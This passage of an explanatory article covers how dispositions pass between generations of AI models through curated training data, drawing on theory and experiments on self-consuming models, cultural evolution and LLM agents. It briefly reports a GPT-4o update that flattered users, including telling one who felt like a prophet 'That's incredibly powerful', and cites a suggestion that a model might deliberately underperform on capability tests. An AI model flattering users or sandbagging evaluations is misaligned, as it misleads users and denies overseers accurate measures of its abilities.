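The model also suggests why OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data. Removing the reward sets *s* to zero, but the habit then shrinks by only a tenth per generation, so it takes about seven generations to halve. A filter that removes every goblin answer sets *s* to −1, so none are passed on. But in practice, deleting the examples that show a trait often fails to remove it, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini.

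The model assumes that developers use the same filter for many generations, whereas OpenAI changed its rewards within months. It leaves out chance, and any tendency of the student to favour or avoid goblins regardless of its training data. It also leaves out habits that spread from one personality to another, and reinforcement learning that strengthens a habit before a language model writes any training data. Nobody has measured *r* or *s* for the goblins, and OpenAI didn't publish absolute figures for how often its models mentioned them.

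### Choosing from a model's own output

Before anyone noticed the goblins, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) had worked out a more general version of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They start from how people use image generators. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from images that people have already selected.

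In their theory, each output *x* has a score *r*(*x*), a different quantity from the share *r* above. A person who sees *K* outputs picks output *x*<sub>k</sub> with probability:

*e*<sup>*r*(*x*<sub>k</sub>)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(*x*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + … + *e*<sup>*r*(*x*<sub>K</sub>)</sup>)

Suppose people shown two answers, one with a goblin and one without, prefer the one with the goblin 60% of the time. If they always choose between two answers and the next model trains only on the winners, the share of answers with goblins follows the same formula as Mesoudi's tennis rackets, with *B* equal to 0.2. If they choose from a very large number of answers, the same preference gives *s* = 0.5. If goblin-free writing then made up 10% of each generation's training data, the share with goblins would settle at 44% in the first case and 70% in the second. A developer who picks the best of many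 answers therefore selects more strongly than one who compares pairs, even if both have the same preferences.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that when each model trains only on selected outputs, the average score rises towards the highest score available at the start, and the differences in score disappear. The average rises fastest when scores vary a lot, because there is more to choose between.

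They also showed an unwanted feature spreading along with a wanted one. They trained an image generator on its own pictures of ten kinds of object, such as planes and cats, keeping mainly those that another network classified most confidently. The reward didn't depend directly on the kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the mix of kinds became more and more uneven. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

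Real data is a weaker defence against people who deliberately make bad selections. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not stop hostile curators from steering a model. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that when curators are varied and inconsistent but not hostile, the process still converges without outside data, but small changes in the rewards can upset it.

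### Whose preferences win?

A developer chooses which answers to train a model on. Users then choose which of the new model's answers to share or save, and some of those end up in later training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) examines what survives if the developer (the "Owner") and users (the "Public") keep taking turns indefinitely, with fixed tastes, so that the original human data becomes a negligible part of the total.

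Whether a disposition spreads depends on which outputs the company and its users like best. If they have the same favourites, only those survive, and the more the two sides agree, the faster the original variety is lost. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. For example, if the company likes brief and friendly answers equally, and users like friendly and funny ones equally, the model ends up giving only friendly answers.

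If the Owner and the Public have no favourite outputs in common, the model ends up producing whichever of the Owner's favourites the Public likes best. Suppose the company again likes brief and friendly answers equally, but users like funny answers best and prefer friendly ones to brief ones. The model again becomes friendly, and the funny answers disappear.

Falahati and colleagues also proved that when the two sides have different favourites, a process of this kind can't combine three attractive properties: preserving what only one side likes, giving both sides equal influence, and reaching the same result from every starting point.

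The Owner's advantage may depend on the pool it chooses from. In Falahati and colleagues' theory, that pool closely resembles the model's own output, so the Public's choices barely affect what the Owner sees. If each side chose from a large sample of what the other had just selected, Ferbach and colleagues' formula implies that the two sides' scores would add up. Suppose the Owner scores brief answers 2 and friendly ones 1.9, while the Public scores them 0 and 2. In Falahati and colleagues' theory, the model becomes brief, because brief answers are the Owner's only favourite. If the scores are added, it becomes friendly, whoever chooses first, because friendly answers total 3.9 and brief ones 2.

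In their experiment with language models, GPT-2 wrote short texts for an Owner and a Public who wanted different lengths. When the Public wanted five or six words, the texts converged on about four. But the paper gives the Owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is unclear whether the texts matched the Owner's preference or fell between the two preferences.

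Users' preferences can also overpower a developer's. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward outweighed the main ones, and the model began to validate almost anything. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." The training had looked good on OpenAI's own measures, but once the company noticed the problem, it could still overrule its users, and it withdrew the update after three days.

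### When tastes change too

People may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this to the theory in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by letting users' preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. If the model trains only on selected output, any kind of output can then become permanently dominant, provided it starts out common enough and close enough to users' tastes.

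They tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. But when 90% of each round's training pictures were real and evenly mixed, all ten kinds of picture stayed about equally common, whichever kind the users had preferred at first.

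Wei and colleagues proved that enough real data always leads to a single outcome, but with this experiment's settings, their guarantee would apply only if the model's own pictures made up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The evidence that 10% was safe comes from the experiment, not the proof.

The choice of real data also matters. To protect frogs, horses, ships and trucks, Wei and colleagues chose real pictures that included more of them. All four stayed above a target of 8% when only a third of the training pictures were real. Evenly mixed real pictures were not enough even when they made up half of the training data. A developer who knows which disposition to protect may therefore need less human writing than one who adds it indiscriminately.

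Companies also train on text from one another's models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that learn from each other's output as well as their own. For an isolated model, more selection among its answers by its users always brings it closer to what they want. With two models, the first model's selected answers also change the second, whose answers then change the first. If this feedback pushes the first model away from what its users want, and is strong enough, more selection leaves them worse off.

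## Do inherited dispositions build up, as human culture does?

A filter or reward can make a disposition common in every new model without adding anything to it. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that researchers introduced, but no meerkat then finds a better way to eat them. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) use this example in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* to show what doesn't count as cumulative. They set four requirements for cumulative culture: somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, producing further improvements.

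Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In one experiment, a pigeon learned a route home and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. Researchers kept replacing the more experienced bird, and after five generations the routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown alone or in fixed pairs. The four criteria are less demanding than Boyd and Richerson's, since they don't require a result that no individual could have invented. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that human success depends on further features, such as skills that build on earlier ones, as calculus builds on arithmetic. They found no evidence of these features in other species.

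The owl preference doesn't meet even the lower standard. It lasted ten generations but weakened, and no student improved on what its teacher had. The goblins became more frequent, but that may just mean that one variant was spreading, as with the eggs.

### Skills that build up

Skills can accumulate in machines. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning on tasks such as visiting goals on a grid in the right order. Every generation started from random weights. A new agent could at first always watch the best agent of the previous generation, but the chance of this fell steadily to zero during training. The new agent was rewarded only for its own performance, not for imitation.

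Cook and colleagues counted this as accumulation only if the last of *G* generations, each trained for *T* steps, beat a single agent with the same total experience:

score after *G* generations of *T* steps > score of one agent after *G* × *T* steps

In a task of learning a sequence of digits, one generation of accumulation was enough to beat a lone agent that had trained for the length of five generations. In the grid task, the lineage beat a lone agent that had trained for the length of four. In a route-planning task, two generations were enough to beat a lone agent that had trained for the length of five, but later generations improved much less.

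Part of the advantage came from starting afresh. The solitary agents tended to settle too early on a mediocre solution, and resetting part of their network also helped them. But agents did best with both resets and a predecessor to watch.

Language models have since done something similar with mathematics. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small models solved problems and checked one another's answers. A solution entered a shared memory only if every other model accepted it, and the models then trained on the stored solutions. Their average scores on four sets of test questions rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, and they beat the best solitary self-training method by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

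Checking the work mattered most. The four models averaged about 41.5 before training and 54.8 afterwards, but only 37.8 when they learned from one another's unchecked work. However, the models kept their weights between rounds, so they were more like a group of colleagues improving together than a series of newcomers.

### Keeping a method that is hard to learn

People can preserve a difficult skill by choosing carefully whom to copy. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) asked 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order. Participants compared two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons. They were divided into 20 populations and 12 generations. In half the populations, people could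 see how well members of the previous generation had done before choosing whom to learn from.

Two methods became common. Selection sort always makes the same 15 comparisons, so it is easy to explain. In gnome sort, each comparison depends on the results of earlier ones. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to learn. Selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations where people couldn't see scores, and gnome sort eight of the ten where they could. About 65% of people who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves, but enough people chose such teachers for gnome sort to persist.

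Thompson and colleagues also gave some people 52 attempts alone, as many as four generations would have had in total. These people did worse than those who had chosen their teachers by score, but better than those who couldn't see scores. However, the result is better evidence that people preserve discoveries than that they build on them, because about 13% of the first generation had already found gnome sort by themselves.

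The same is true of strategies that come from AI. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, first published in 2025, people made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. The best strategy, which could earn up to 2,650 points, was to accept three early losses to reach the 400-point links. Someone who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000. A machine found the best strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. Of the 600 people in groups without machines, one found it, and four others then learned it.

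In the other 15 groups, three machines took part in the first generation only. The strategy survived in nine of these groups until the last generation, four generations after the machines had left. About 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer available, which helped preserve the strategy. They had to apply it to new networks, so they couldn't just memorise the machine's moves. But nobody improved on it, and the task left little room for improvement.

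In an earlier experiment, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm improved people's performance only temporarily, and people seemed to copy its solutions less often than equally good human ones.

### Has anyone seen a disposition build up?

Cooperation among AI agents is perhaps the nearest case. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. All the agents gained if everyone gave, but each did better in the short run by keeping its resources. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations.

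The strategies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more elaborate. One first-generation strategy was to give 40% at first and then the average of three earlier donations, within fixed limits. One tenth-generation strategy was to start at 62%, weight the three donations differently and give less to agents that had been stingy. Not every addition was an improvement, because this strategy also included a rule to give more in the final rounds, which the agents never applied because they didn't know when the game would end.

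Cooperation grew in only three of the five Claude groups, the ones that had started out slightly more generous. Groups of GPT-4o agents became less generous over time. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, so Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out a simpler explanation for the differences, which is that Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when it rewrites it. Boyd and Richerson would call that guided variation.

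Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included a control for this. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different system prompts and had them do arithmetic for 25 rounds. Agents that ran out of money were replaced, and Claude wrote each replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The researchers didn't tell the agents how they earned money. In one market, wrong answers were expensive, while in another they cost nothing but agents paid for every token they wrote. In the control, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

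| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 383 |

Accuracy rose even with random replacement, though not statistically significantly, perhaps because Claude tends to write prompts that encourage longer working. Selection still made a clear difference, because both markets ended with accuracy significantly different from the control's. A habit of working carefully or hastily is quite like a disposition. However, a rising average could come from either a series of improvements or the spread of one good early prompt.

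In both experiments, agents passed on their habits through prompts, and no model's weights changed. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them to weaker agents that couldn't have built one alone. That study has the same limitation, and a language is a skill rather than a disposition.

Roe and colleagues trained successive models on one another's writing. They measured how strongly each model showed a disposition and how coherent its writing was, but not whether the disposition had become more elaborate. A model could score higher for mysticism because its mysticism had become richer or merely more intense. A search found no study in which models elaborated a disposition step by step through training, though one may exist.

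Such a study could look for a disposition that improves from one model to the next. Suppose a first model points out users' mistakes. Its successor also learns to say how sure it is, and the next learns to explain the mistakes that matter and leave trivial ones alone. If each step depended on the one before and left users better off, honesty would have built up much as a technology does.

### What would count as an improvement?

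A shorter route is better for a pigeon, but it is less obvious what makes one disposition better than another. Mesoudi and Thornton define performance by what individuals desire or try to maximise, including the attractiveness of art and clothing. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* examines whether changes in artistic taste can count as improvements in this sense. It is similarly hard to say whether a model's fondness for owls is an improvement, unless somebody wants a model with that preference.

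The dispositions that earn a higher reward are often not the ones that serve users. In Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, agents became better at making money but nearly useless to anyone who wanted the right answer. Roe and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with a model that deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, if its training rewards cautious answers.

A disposition could also change in ways that make it more likely to be passed on. Mesoudi and Thornton discuss a related idea, "cultural fitness", and cite models in which a harmful practice spreads because it is easier to see than a better one. Among language models, a preference that left clearer traces in number lists would pass to students more reliably. But if spreading counts as improvement, almost any disposition that spreads meets the third requirement, including the goblins. A more informative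 test is to choose a separate measure beforehand, such as the quality of users' decisions, and check whether it rises over several generations.

### Does restarting prevent accumulation?

Restarting every generation from the same base model does not necessarily prevent dispositions from building up. People start from scratch at birth, and Cook and colleagues' agents started from random weights. The agents' skills still accumulated because each agent could watch a good predecessor and then improve through its own rewards. In Boyd and Richerson's example of stone tools, by contrast, a better way of making flakes is lost when its inventor dies if everyone else has to work out toolmaking alone.

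A student model that only imitates its teacher has no such way to improve. If it happens to write something better than its teacher would have, training doesn't reward the difference. For the improvement to be passed on, somebody has to notice the better student and use it as the next teacher.

Henrich's formula for skill in a population, −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*), gives a rough idea of what this requires. Suppose a student typically falls short of its teacher by twice the spread between students, so *α* = 2*β*. With one student per generation, ln *N* is zero and the disposition gets worse by about 1.4*β* each generation. If the developer instead trains five students and keeps the best, the disposition improves by about 0.2*β*. Nobody has measured *α* or *β* for a model's disposition, and the formula assumes the developer can recognise the best student. But if copying is fairly faithful,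 a few students per generation could be enough for a disposition to build up.

### Running out of variety

Choosing the best agents also removes alternatives. After 25 rounds of Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, an average of 6.7 of the 20 original agents still had descendants under random replacement, compared with 5.1 when wrong answers cost money and 1.3 when tokens did. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

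This does not necessarily stop improvement, because Claude varied each prompt it copied, so agents with a common ancestor could still differ. Student models trained only to imitate one teacher have fewer sources of novelty. Zhuang's results suggest that mixing different models helps, since a mixed group improved faster and reached a higher level than groups of models of similar size.

Copying that is too reliable can also limit accumulation. In some of Cook and colleagues' experiments, agents first learned how to learn from a demonstrator that made deliberate mistakes. When the demonstrator was too accurate, later generations accumulated less, apparently because the agents had come to rely on copying and explored too little. Agents didn't learn to copy well enough if the demonstrator was too unreliable.

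### A ratchet that developers supply

Developers can keep a lineage of models from losing its gains, as a ratchet keeps a wheel from turning back, by saving good answers, keeping the same reward and building each model on the last one's weights. A lineage that couldn't accumulate anything by itself might then do so. Removing the shared memory from Zhuang's system lowered the average score from 54.8 to 49.6, and preventing the models from training on what they had collected lowered it to 45.5. Carrying weights over during preference training also made dispositions grow stronger in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

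A process can rely on outside help and still be just as cultural. People also rely on libraries and schools, and Mesoudi and Thornton suggest that the more open-ended kinds of human cultural accumulation may need institutions such as patents, which reward inventors for knowledge that others could otherwise copy for free.

Dispositions might build up mostly through documents that describe the traits a model should have, which developers can use as training data. If a company had its latest model revise these documents after every release, and kept only the revisions that helped users, a disposition could become more refined even if every model started from the same base. Much of what built up would then be in the documents and in the company's judgement of them. A company can also reverse the build-up of a disposition, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the reward that had favoured goblins.

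An experiment could separate the developers' contribution from the models'. Researchers could train every student from the same base model, pass on only the previous generation's writing, and choose the next teacher by how well it corrects users' mistakes. For comparison, they could run a second lineage with teachers chosen at random, and train a single model for as long as the whole first lineage. If the first lineage's last student corrected mistakes better than the second lineage's last student and the single model, and had improved in several steps, this disposition would meet Mesoudi and Thornton's requirements. If choosing teachers at random worked just as well, the improvement would come more from what the base model already tended to do.
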